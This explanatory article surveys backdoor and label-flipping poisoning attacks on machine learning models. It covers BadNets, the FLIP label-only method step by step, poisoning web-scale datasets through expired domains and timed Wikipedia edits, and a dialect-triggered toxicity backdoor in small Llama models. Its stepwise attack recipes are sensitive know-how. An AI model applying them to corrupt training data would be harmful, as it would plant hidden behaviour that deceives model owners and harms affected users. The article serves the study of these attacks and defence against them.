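# Clean-Label and Perturbed-Label Backdoor Attacks on Machine Learning

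## Background: labels, triggers and who supplies training data

In a backdoor attack, the attacker corrupts part of a machine learning model's training data so that the trained model gives an output of the attacker's choosing whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and behaves normally otherwise. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on deep neural networks in 2017. Most of the work since then has dealt with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. The early attacks assumed that the attacker could alter both the training images and their labels. Much of the later research is about attackers who can alter only the labels or only the images.

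### How a classifier learns from labels

In supervised learning, a developer gives a training algorithm a large collection of examples. Each example pairs an input $x$, such as a photograph, with a label $y$, such as "truck". The classifier is a function $f_\theta$ with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. For every input it outputs one probability per class, and its prediction is the class with the highest probability. Training searches for parameters that make these outputs agree with the labels. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the goal as

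$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. A network that puts 90% on the right label then incurs a loss of about 0.1, and one that puts 1% on it incurs about 4.6.

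Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so training proceeds in small steps. At each step the algorithm draws a batch $B$ of examples, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which a change of parameters raises the loss fastest), and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

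The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, train a small image network with a typical setup of 200 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 256, which takes roughly 39,000 steps.

Neither formula describes what a truck is. The loss depends only on whether the output matches the label, so training can lower it by making the model rely on any feature that tends to accompany the label "truck", such as wheels, a grey road surface, or a photographer's watermark that happens to appear mostly on truck pictures. If someone changes a photograph's label from "truck" to "deer", the same photograph pushes the parameters in a different direction at every step that includes it.

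When an attacker has added poisoned examples to the training data, Guo and colleagues split the training loss into two sums, one over the unpoisoned examples and one over the poisoned ones. The training algorithm minimises the total and cannot distinguish the two parts. A modern network usually has enough parameters to fit both, so it learns the ordinary task from the unpoisoned examples and the attacker's rule from the poisoned ones.

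### Triggers, classes and the two measurements

$T(x)$ denotes the input $x$ with the trigger applied. The trigger may be a few bright pixels in a corner, a faint wave pattern across the whole image, or a physical object such as sunglasses. The source class is the true class of the inputs that the attacker wants the model to misclassify, and the target class is the class the attacker wants the model to output for them. An attacker who wants trucks to be classified as deer has "truck" as the source class and "deer" as the target class. Some attacks have a single source class, while in others the attacker wants inputs of every class to be classified as the target.

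An attack has to do well on two counts at once. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the target class. In the form that Dey and Islam use,

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x) = y\big]$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{src}}|} \sum_{x\in D_{\text{src}}} \mathbf{1}\big[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}}\big]$$

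Here $f$ is the model's predicted class, $D_{\text{test}}$ is the test set, $D_{\text{src}}$ is its source-class subset, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. If the test set holds 1,000 trucks and the model classifies 940 of them as deer once they carry the trigger, the attack success rate is 94%. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) calls this quantity "poison test accuracy".

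Papers differ in which inputs they average over. Guo and colleagues count triggered images from every class except the target. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole test set. Read literally, it counts images that already belong to the target class as successes, so a perfect model with no backdoor would score 10% on ten classes of equal size. Even when only source-class images are counted, a model with no backdoor can score above zero because it misclassifies some images. Dey and Islam trained a network on clean labels and found that it classified 6.1% of triggered dog images as cats, but only 0.1% of triggered truck images as deer.

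The poisoning rate measures the attacker's effort. Guo and colleagues define it as the number of poisoned examples divided by the total number of examples in the poisoned training set, and they define a second ratio within each class. For example, an attacker who alters 500 images of one class, in a set of 50,000 images with ten equal classes, has poisoned 1% of the data but 10% of that class.

The owner of a model ordinarily sees only its clean accuracy. A good backdoor leaves that number nearly unchanged, while poisoning that has no trigger and only makes the model worse tends to lower it noticeably. However, the US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, classes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. Corrupting the training set achieves nothing until someone puts the trigger on an input that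 the deployed model will read.

### The original recipe

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) set the pattern for most later work. In its scenario, a user sends a network design and a training set to an outside company and gets back a trained model. The user accepts the model if its accuracy on held-out examples is high enough. The company is the attacker. It cannot change the design without the user noticing, so it has to put the backdoor in the parameters.

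Their first experiments used MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The attacker copies a random share of the training images and stamps each copy with the trigger, either one bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels. The attacker then labels the copies as the target class, adds them to the training set, and trains as usual. The originals stay in the set, so a copied handwritten 1, for example, appears once labeled "1" and once with a bright pixel and the label "5". The two images differ only in that pixel, so the network must respond to it to reduce its loss on both. *Checkerboard (2026)*, a paper on trigger design, describes the trigger in such attacks as a "strong discriminative shortcut".

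Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of source and target digits with the single-pixel trigger. In the worst case, the model gave the attacker's label on all but 0.09% of triggered images. Its error on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, which had an error of 0.5%. In a harder version, where the model had to label every triggered digit as the next one up, the attack still worked on more than 99% of images. Backdoored images making up 10% of the training data were enough. The researchers found filters (small pattern detectors) in the network's first layer that had specialised in the trigger. In the journal version, *BadNets* (2019), Gu, Liu and colleagues conclude that validation testing cannot detect the attack because the validation set contains only clean images.

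The second experiment used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three broad classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were a yellow square, an image of a bomb and an image of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored models classified stop signs as speed limits 90.3% of the time with the yellow square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

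The 2017 paper reports that the backdoor lowers clean accuracy by less than 1%, but its own figures show a larger drop for one of the three triggers. Average accuracy was 90.0% for the honestly trained model, 89.3% with the yellow square, 90.2% with the flower and 87.1% with the bomb. On speed-limit signs, the target class, the bomb reduced accuracy from 88.3% to 76.3%, which an owner might have noticed by checking accuracy for each class.

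The *BadNets* attacker also controlled more than the training data. In some of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and batch size to get training to converge. A company that runs the training can change these settings, but someone who only contributes images or labels cannot.

### Who controls what

Guo and colleagues divide dataset creation into two jobs, collecting raw samples and labelling them. Different people often do each job, which gives three ways of dividing control.

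| The attacker controls | Resulting attack | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and labels | Dirty-label | An outside company that trains the model; a supplier of ready-labelled examples; the owner of a web page at the time a dataset maker collects its images and captions |
| Labels only | Label-only | Hired annotators; a teacher model that labels the user's own inputs |
| Inputs only | Clean-label | Someone who takes over a web address already listed in a dataset; people who submit files for others to label |

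Open web data appears in two rows because what a supplier can change depends on when they control the web page. Several large collections of captioned images contain no images. They are lists of web addresses, each with a caption that software took from the surrounding page, and every user downloads the pictures afresh. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that anyone can buy the domain names once they expire. The page's original owner could influence both the picture and the caption, but the new owner can change only the picture, because the dataset maker has already recorded the caption.

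Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of the roughly 400 million listed in LAION-400M. They bought a few expired domains themselves and, over six months, logged more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out this attack, but as of 2023 there was no evidence of it. They found no suspicious domains in LAION-400M, and the one they found in another dataset belonged to a reseller serving advertisements.

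Text collections have a similar weakness. Many training sets draw on periodic copies of Wikipedia, which are made by visiting articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues showed that a vandal can therefore time an edit to land just before the article is copied. Even if editors revert the change within minutes, it stays in the copy. The vandal writes the whole passage, which for a language model can amount to controlling both the prompt and the answer.

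Hired annotators control the labels but not the images, the reverse of someone who buys an expired domain. Jha and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images that anonymous workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled by hand for small fees. These workers vary in quality and make many honest mistakes, and Jha and colleagues argue that a colluding group could hide among them. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't rest on a measurement of how often collusion happens. CIFAR-10's creators personally verified every label their paid labellers submitted, but that seems impractical for a collection as large as ImageNet.

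Labels can come from a teacher model instead of human annotators. In distillation, a user trains a student model on the outputs of an existing teacher, often one that somebody else has shared. Even if the user's images are clean, every label may come from someone the user doesn't know. A human annotator normally has to name one class, but a teacher can supply soft labels, which give a probability for every class. An attacker who controls the teacher can choose those probabilities freely, though this alone does not establish that a backdoor can reach the student.

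Some attackers control the inputs but not the labels because someone else does the labelling. In malware detection, an example NIST gives, anyone can submit a program file to a threat intelligence platform, and anti-virus signatures or other external methods then determine its label. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities (2025)* makes the same point about human annotators and trusted labelling pipelines. An honest labeller will label an attacker's altered image of a deer as a deer, so the attack has to work with the correct label.

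### Names for the attacks

Papers use different names for backdoor attacks that change training labels. Guo and colleagues contrast clean-label attacks with "corrupted-label" ones, while *NT-ML (2025)*, a paper on defences, uses "poisoned-label". In both definitions, an attacker who changes labels also adds a trigger to the images, so neither covers attacks that change only labels. The broader term "perturbed-label attack" covers any backdoor attack that changes training labels. It includes dirty-label attacks such as *BadNets*, which put the wrong label on an image that carries the trigger, and label-only attacks, which leave every training image unchanged.

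Some papers use "clean-image" for a label-only attack, which falsifies some training labels but leaves the images unaltered. The term is easy to confuse with "clean-label", which describes an attack that alters some images and keeps the labels correct.

### The test beds

Four image collections account for most of the experiments on these attacks.

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as truck, deer, dog and cat. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, gives 5,000 training images for every class.
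- CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but in 100 classes with 500 training images each.
- Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, with 200 classes of 500 training images at 64 by 64 pixels.
- ImageNet is the large collection that the Mechanical Turk workers labelled. Experiments usually use a subset of about 1.2 million training images in roughly 1,000 classes.

A clean-label attacker usually alters images that already belong to the target class, so the size of that class limits how much of the training set the attacker can poison. Altering every image in the class would poison 10% of the training set on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

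## How a backdoor differs from poisoning that lowers accuracy

Wrong labels can make a classifier less accurate without creating a backdoor. The oldest attacks on labels had this purpose and used no trigger. Jha and colleagues note that changing labels is enough for poisoning without a trigger, whereas researchers generally believed that a backdoor also needed altered images. Anyone who reports a label-only backdoor therefore has to show that the trigger, rather than general damage to the model, causes the wrong answers.

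### Three objectives

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by goal into untargeted, targeted and backdoor attacks. It uses "untargeted" for poisoning that lowers accuracy. A targeted attacker wants a wrong answer on particular inputs, in the simplest case just one. In the table, $f'$ is the victim model, trained on the corrupted data, and $x^*$ is the input a targeted attacker has picked.

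| Attack | What the attacker tries to maximise | Effect on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-degrading poisoning | $\Pr[f'(x) \neq y]$ over ordinary inputs | Falls as far as the attacker can push it |
| Targeted poisoning of one input | $\Pr[f'(x^*) = y_{\text{target}}]$ | Almost none |
| Backdoor | attack success rate $+\ \lambda\,\times$ clean accuracy | Small, if the attack is any good |

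Jha and colleagues write the backdoor objective with a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much attack success the attacker will give up to preserve a point of clean accuracy.

An attacker who wants to lower accuracy tries to maximise the error that a validation set estimates, so a more effective attack is easier to detect. A backdoor causes errors on inputs that contain the trigger, and the validation set contains none. Targeted poisoning is nearly as hard to detect, because one misclassified image in a test set of 10,000 changes clean accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

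Zhao and colleagues point out that a victim may notice label flipping through abnormal test errors, but only after paying for the training run, so the attack still works as a denial of service. The victim can't detect it earlier from training error. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which deep networks fitted completely random labels with zero training error and then failed on new data.

The validation labels also have to be right. If the same dishonest annotators labelled the validation images, a model that reproduces their wrong labels will score well. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) is otherwise optimistic about bad labels, but still calls for test sets that experts have checked.

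### Label flipping as an accuracy attack

Spam filters were an early target because they learn from mail that outsiders send. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled only 1% of the SpamBayes filter's training messages could make it useless. Mason described the method in *interesting paper*, a 2008 post to the filter's mailing list, as loading spam with huge dictionaries of words. Once the filter had learned from those messages, it blocked more legitimate mail. The attacker needed to change only the text of the messages, so poisoning that lowers accuracy, like a backdoor, can work without changing labels.

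According to *BadLabel* (2023), label flipping proper began in 2010, when Barreno and colleagues gave benign emails the label "spam". Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, then studied the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary placed as far as possible from the examples on either side. A more thorough treatment followed in 2015, which its authors reposted later: Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*. In slightly simplified notation, their attacker solves

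$$\max_{z}\; R(f_z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[z_i \neq y_i] \le m$$

where $y$ are the true labels, $z$ the labels after the attack, $f_z$ the classifier that results from training on $z$, $R$ its expected error against the truth, and $m$ the number of flips the attacker can afford. A label-only backdoor attacker faces the same problem with a different quantity in place of $R$.

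There are too many possible sets of label flips to search them all, so Xiao and colleagues devised shortcuts. One looks for flipped labels that the original classifier fits badly but a new classifier could fit easily. Another builds groups of flips that do more damage together. On artificial data with 200 training points, 20 flips chosen the second way raised the test error from 2.5% to 21.75%. On five real datasets, with 500 training examples drawn from each, flipping a well-chosen 20% of the labels brought the error close to 50%, which is no better than random guessing between two classes. Flipping 20% at random, or flipping the labels of the points nearest to or farthest from the boundary, brought the error to barely 30%.

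These are worst cases because the attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm exactly. One of the same shortcuts did much less damage in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). There the attacker could add label-flipped examples equal to 3% of the Enron email dataset, the owner filtered out outliers before training, and test error rose by 2%. The paper concludes that an attacker who can change only labels has little power compared with one who can also change the inputs. The smaller budget must account for part of the difference between the two results.

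Label flipping has one practical advantage in that it adds no strange-looking artefacts to the data, as the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) mentions. The data's owner has to compare each input with its label to find anything wrong. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, proposed automating this by detecting suspicious points and relabelling them.

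All of this early work was on simple models, mostly with two classes. *BadLabel* extended the attack to deep networks with many classes, as a hard test for training methods designed for noisy labels. In that setting, where the errors are placed matters a great deal.

### Scattered errors and concentrated errors

Rolnick and colleagues took correctly labelled images and added copies with random labels. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network still classified more than 90% of test images correctly with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. On CIFAR-10, another network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

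Their explanation is that averaging gradients over a batch roughly cancels the effect of random labels, which push the parameters in many different directions. The correct label appears slightly more often than any single wrong one, so its pushes add up. More noise shrinks the useful part of the gradient without reversing it, and larger batches help because they cancel more of the noise.

Another experiment on MNIST used noise that favoured certain wrong classes, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under noise spread evenly across the classes until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one.

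Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, worked out where the limits lie. Suppose there are $K$ classes, a share $\alpha$ of the labels is wrong, and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes. If $p_k(x)$ is the true probability that input $x$ belongs to class $k$, the probability that its noisy label is $k$ is

$$q_k(x) = \frac{\alpha}{K-1} + \left(1 - \frac{\alpha K}{K-1}\right) p_k(x)$$

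The bracket is positive when $\alpha < (K-1)/K$. In that case $q_k$ rises with $p_k$, so the most probable class under the noisy labels is also the true most probable class. With ten classes, this holds as long as evenly spread errors affect less than 90% of the labels.

The result is different when all the errors in a class have the same wrong label. A clear image of a truck might then be labeled "truck" with probability $1-\alpha$ and "deer" with probability $\alpha$, so "deer" becomes the more likely label once $\alpha$ exceeds one half. Priebe and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with both kinds of noise. For the second kind, they moved labels from each class to the next. The networks came close to the theoretical limit under both kinds of noise.

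These limits hold strictly only as the amount of data grows without bound, but they still give a fair idea of how many labels an attacker must corrupt. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who scatters errors evenly would have to corrupt 45,000 of the 50,000 labels to reach the limit, while one who only wants trucks to be classified as deer would need to corrupt 2,500, which is half of the truck class and 5% of the training set. Flipping a label also does more harm than the noise Rolnick and colleagues added, because it removes a correct label as well as supplying a wrong one, and they found that losing correct examples did more damage than adding wrong ones.

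Neither paper covers an attacker who chooses which truck images to relabel. Rolnick and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial noise, and the formula from Priebe and colleagues assumes that images within a class are mislabeled at random.

### Random flips from truck to deer

Jha and colleagues ran this one-way case as a baseline for their label-only backdoor. They picked CIFAR-10 truck images at random, relabelled them as deer, and trained a network on the result. They added the trigger, a faint wave pattern, only at test time. With 1,000 flips, the attack success rate was 16.2% and clean accuracy was 90.95%. With 5,000 flips, the success rate rose to 94.9% and clean accuracy fell to 82.97%.

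The training set contains only 5,000 trucks, so after 5,000 flips no image in it is labeled "truck", and the network has learned that trucks are deer. It would probably classify a truck as a deer with or without the wave pattern, so the 94.9% success rate doesn't show that the attack created a strong backdoor in addition to lowering accuracy.

Clean accuracy can be used to check this reading at the smaller budgets too. Trucks make up a tenth of the test images, so if the flips damage only the truck class, ten times the drop in clean accuracy estimates the share of ordinary trucks that the network stops classifying correctly. The drop is measured from 92.38%, the clean accuracy of a network trained with no flips. The last two columns of the table compare the estimate with the reported success rate.

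| Random flips | Share of truck class relabelled | Clean accuracy | Ten times the accuracy lost | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 91.71% | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 90.95% | 14.3% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 30% | 90.04% | 23.4% | 23.0% |
| 2,500 | 50% | 87.64% | 47.4% | 42.9% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 82.97% | 94.1% | 94.9% |

The two columns never differ by more than 4.5 points, and neither is consistently higher. The network seems to misclassify triggered trucks about as often as trucks in general. At 2,500 flips, where Priebe and colleagues put the tipping point, the network classifies a little under half of the trucks as deer.

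This is an inference from overall accuracy. Counting how many untriggered trucks each network classifies as deer would test it directly. But the set-up gives no reason to expect anything else, because no training image contained the wave pattern and the images to relabel were picked at random, so nothing in the data linked the pattern to deer. When Jha and colleagues instead used optimisation to choose 1,000 labels to flip, the attack success rate was 99.4%.

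### Flips and triggers in one set-up

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, ran label flipping and a dirty-label backdoor through the same pipeline on TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, two models that classify rows of a table. Developers train such a model once on a large scale. A user then supplies labelled rows along with each new row to classify, without further training. The attacker corrupts those labelled rows. This stretches the usual meaning of a backdoor because the model's parameters never change, but the labelled rows serve as the training set.

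The task was to separate benign network traffic from attacks, using two public datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. Each run used 2,000 labelled rows, half benign, and 1,000 test rows, and the researchers repeated every configuration five times. For label flipping, they relabelled malicious rows as benign without changing the features. For the backdoor, they labelled selected rows as benign and set some of their features to ten standard deviations above the average, a deliberately conspicuous trigger. The poisoning rate ranged from 0.5% to 20%.

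| CIC-IDS2017 | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping at 5%: clean accuracy | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Label flipping at 20%: clean accuracy | 98.9% | 88.2% |
| Backdoor at 0.5%: attack success rate | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| Backdoor at 20%: attack success rate | 100% | 100% |
| Backdoor at 20%: clean accuracy | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Ten triggered rows out of 2,000 made the models accept nearly all triggered attack traffic as benign. Flipping labels had little effect except at the highest rate, where it mainly affected TabICL, whose accuracy varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 7.3 points). Results on N-BaIoT were similar. TabICL's accuracy fell to 86.9% when 20% of labels were flipped, and with ten triggered rows the backdoor attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on both models.

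At 20% poisoning, TabICL lost more than a tenth of its accuracy when the mislabelled rows looked like ordinary attack traffic, but almost none when the relabelled rows carried a trigger. This is plausibly because the trigger lets the model tell the corrupted rows apart, so it can follow the attacker's rule for them and the ordinary rule for everything else. Without a trigger, the wrong labels contradict the right ones on similar rows.

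Nassiri and colleagues measured only clean accuracy for the label flips, so the study has no attack success rate for flipped labels to compare with the backdoor's. They also tested XGBoost, a conventional method based on decision trees, but trained it on clean data. It kept an accuracy of 99.8% and never misclassified a triggered attack. This shows that the trigger does not fool an unpoisoned XGBoost model, but not whether XGBoost resists poisoning.

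A weaker attacker in the same study could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows to supply. It filled up to 20% of the training set with rows close to the opposite class, but accuracy stayed above 99% throughout. Both datasets are easy for these models, so label flips and row selection might do more damage on a harder task.

### When the difference is one of degree

The truck example suggests a way to compare all these attacks on one scale. Suppose a share $\pi$ of ordinary inputs has the feature that causes the wrong answer, and the model gets a share $s$ of those inputs wrong. If it would otherwise have got them right, clean accuracy falls by about $\pi s$.

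$\pi$ is zero for a wave pattern that no ordinary photograph contains, so the owner sees no loss of accuracy. It is 0.0001 for one chosen image in a test set of 10,000. When the feature is being a truck, $\pi$ is 0.1, and a success rate of 94.9% predicts a loss of about 9.5 points, close to the 9.4 that Jha and colleagues measured. $\pi$ is 1 for accuracy-degrading poisoning. Zhao and colleagues have a category for the middle of this range, the single-class attack, which destroys accuracy on one class and preserves it on the rest. The 5,000 random flips fit that category much better than the definition of a backdoor.

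A trigger can also be a feature that some people's inputs always have. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, used African American Vernacular English as the trigger. They fine-tuned small Llama language models on ordinary instructions mixed with a few prompts in that dialect, each paired with a toxic, stereotyped response. When these examples made up 1% of the data, the smaller model's replies to prompts in the dialect became markedly more toxic, while those to the same prompts in Standard American English changed comparatively little. The attack is built like a backdoor, but nobody has to add the trigger at test time, and it harms everyone who writes in the dialect. Whether the model's owner notices depends on how much of the dialect the test set contains.

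Label-only backdoors lower accuracy even on inputs without the trigger. The *BadNets* attacker adds stamped copies and leaves the correctly labelled originals in place. A label-only attacker cannot put the trigger in the training set, so each flip turns a correctly labelled example into a mislabelled one. The 1,000 optimised flips lowered clean accuracy by 1.70 points, slightly more than the 1.43 points lost to 1,000 random flips.

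Clean accuracy therefore can't tell an owner which of these two attacks has taken place, or whether there was an attack and not just careless labelling. An owner who has never seen a clean version of the labels doesn't know that the figure should have been 92.38%. The two attacks come apart only when the same inputs are compared with and without the trigger:

$$\text{effect of the trigger} = \Pr[f'(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}}] - \Pr[f'(x) = y_{\text{target}}]$$

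where $x$ ranges over inputs of the source class. For 1,000 random flips the estimate is 16.2% minus roughly 14%, which is within the run-to-run variation of the experiment. For the optimised flips, suppose that the whole accuracy loss fell on trucks. That would account for about 17% of them, on top of the few that a clean network gets wrong anyway. The trigger would still be responsible for the wrong answer on roughly 80% of trucks.

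## Choosing label flips that imitate a backdoored model

FLIP, short for Flipping Labels to Inject Poison, is the method that chose the 1,000 optimised flips. Jha and colleagues presented it as the first label-only backdoor attack that works with an arbitrary trigger. Earlier label-only attacks only worked if the attacker could choose the trigger. A FLIP attacker starts with a fixed trigger and target class. The attacker privately trains a backdoored model on doctored images, as in *BadNets*, and then searches for labels that make training on clean images change a network's parameters in the same directions as the doctored images did.

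### A training run inside an optimisation problem

With $z$ for the labels after the attack, as in the label-flipping attacks on support vector machines, the attacker would ideally solve

$$\max_{z}\; \text{ASR}(\theta_z) + \lambda\, \text{CA}(\theta_z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_z = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and CA is clean accuracy. This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation sits inside another. The attacker picks the labels, but their value depends on the parameters $\theta_z$ that the victim's training run will produce from them.

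An attacker can't choose the flips by trial and error, because there are more than $10^{2100}$ ways to choose which 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to relabel, and testing each choice means training a network, which took Jha and colleagues about 40 minutes. The usual way to handle so many unknowns is to follow a gradient, but here the attacker would have to compute it back through every step of the victim's training. Using the formula also requires knowing the victim's images and network design.

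Jha and colleagues first tried to approximate the inner training run with neural tangent kernels, which treat a network's outputs as linear in its parameters. The method's running time grew with the square of the number of classes, and they could apply it only to two-class problems. FLIP avoids the inner training run by comparing single training steps instead of whole runs.

### Training the surrogate

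The attacker begins with an ordinary dirty-label attack on a private copy of the data. For the truck-to-deer attack on CIFAR-10, Jha and colleagues copied the 5,000 truck images, put the trigger on each copy, labelled the copies "deer", and added them to the 50,000 originals. A batch of 256 images from this combined set contains about 23 triggered trucks on average.

The attacker trains surrogate models (the paper calls them "experts") on this mixture and saves their parameters every 50 batches, or about four times per pass through the data. The standard attack uses 50 surrogates, each with its own random starting parameters and batch order, and the attacker releases none of them. The surrogates train for only 20 passes, compared with the victim's 200, because later checkpoints drift away from the path a victim would follow.

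### Matching a single step

Next, the attacker gives every clean image its own adjustable soft label. For image $x_i$ this takes the form of one number per class, a logit $\ell_{i,c}$, which the softmax function turns into a probability:

$$\tilde{y}_{i,c} = \frac{e^{\ell_{i,c}}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_{i,j}}}$$

The attacker then repeats the following procedure many times.

1. Pick a surrogate and one of its saved checkpoints $\theta_k$ at random.
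2. From $\theta_k$, take one training step on a poisoned batch, which leads to parameters $\theta_{k+1}$.
3. Return to $\theta_k$. Replace every triggered image in the batch with its clean original and every label with the current soft label, and take one step on this altered batch. It leads to parameters $\phi_{k+1}$.
4. Adjust the logits so that $\phi_{k+1}$ would have landed closer to $\theta_{k+1}$.

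The quantity that the fourth step reduces is a normalised squared distance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \frac{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \theta_k \rVert^2}$$

The loss is 0 when the two steps agree exactly and 1 when the step being compared with the surrogate's has length 0. If the surrogate's step has length 0.10 and the two endpoints lie 0.03 apart, the loss is 0.09. Gradients are much larger early in training, so without the denominator the early steps would dominate the result. The procedure changes only the labels, and the attacker has to differentiate through just one training step.

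Jha and colleagues show the outcome in their conference slides with a batch of three images and two classes. The surrogate's labels are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the second belongs to a triggered image. After matching, the corresponding clean images have the soft labels (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.3). Labels change even on images that the dirty-label attack did not alter. Each truck image also gets only one soft label, although it appeared twice in the surrogate's data, once as a plain truck and once as a triggered "deer".

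FLIP adapts this technique from a method for compressing a large dataset into a few synthetic images. *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* (2022) describes how to adjust the images until training on them moves a network's parameters along the same path as training on the full data. FLIP adjusts labels instead of pixels and compares the parameters after one training step instead of several.

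If the loss were exactly zero at every step, a victim model that started with the same parameters as a surrogate would become identical to it, backdoor included. In practice the match is imperfect, and the two models diverge. Jha and colleagues expect this divergence to grow smoothly with the loss as long as training is not too chaotic, but they do not prove it.

### From soft labels to flips

Because annotators have to name one class, FLIP's last step converts the soft labels into a limited number of flips. (A variant called softFLIP, for attackers who control a teacher model, keeps the soft labels.) Each image gets a score, the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class:

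$$s(x_i) = \max_{c \neq y_i} \ell_{i,c} - \ell_{i,y_i}$$

Suppose a truck image ends up with a logit of 2.1 for "truck" and 3.4 for "deer", with all other logits lower. Its score is 3.4 − 2.1 = 1.3, so its soft label gives "deer" about 3.7 times the probability of "truck". If the attacker selects this image, they relabel it "deer". A second truck image with 3.0 for "truck" and 2.4 for "deer" has a score of −0.6 and ranks lower. The attacker relabels the $m$ images with the highest scores and leaves the other labels unchanged, so $m$ sets the trade-off between attack success and clean accuracy.

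The ranking covers the whole training set, and each selected image is given the wrong label with the highest logit. The formula does not specify the attacker's source or target class, but the optimisation still concentrates the flips on those classes. Dey and Islam counted 1,500 flips in each of two attacks. In the truck-to-deer attack, 1,297 of the flipped images were trucks and 1,209 flips used the label "deer". In the dog-to-cat attack, 1,416 of the flipped images were dogs and 1,499 flips used the label "cat". A defender who assumes that every flip involves the same two classes will therefore miss some.

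The score helps identify which labels to flip. Jha and colleagues found that the attack was much weaker when they picked images at random or picked those with the lowest scores. They also added a penalty that favours changing few labels, hoping to get a cleaner selection, but it made almost no difference.

Training one surrogate took about 10 minutes and generating one set of labels took about 40, so an attacker who uses only one surrogate needs less than an hour on one graphics processor.

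### Success rates with full knowledge

In the main experiments, the attacker knows the victim's images, network design and training settings, but not its random starting parameters or batch order. Jha and colleagues tried three triggers. The first is the faint wave pattern from the random-flip baseline, which changes each pixel by at most 6 on a scale of 255. The second puts a 3-by-3-pixel black-and-white patch in each corner, and the third replaces the colour of three pixels. The table gives averages over ten victim models for truck-to-deer attacks on ResNet-32, a small image network with about half a million parameters.

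| Flips | Clean accuracy (wave) | Success, wave | Success, corner patches | Success, three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.38% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 150 | 92.26% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 92.09% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 91.73% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 90.68% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 | 89.87% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

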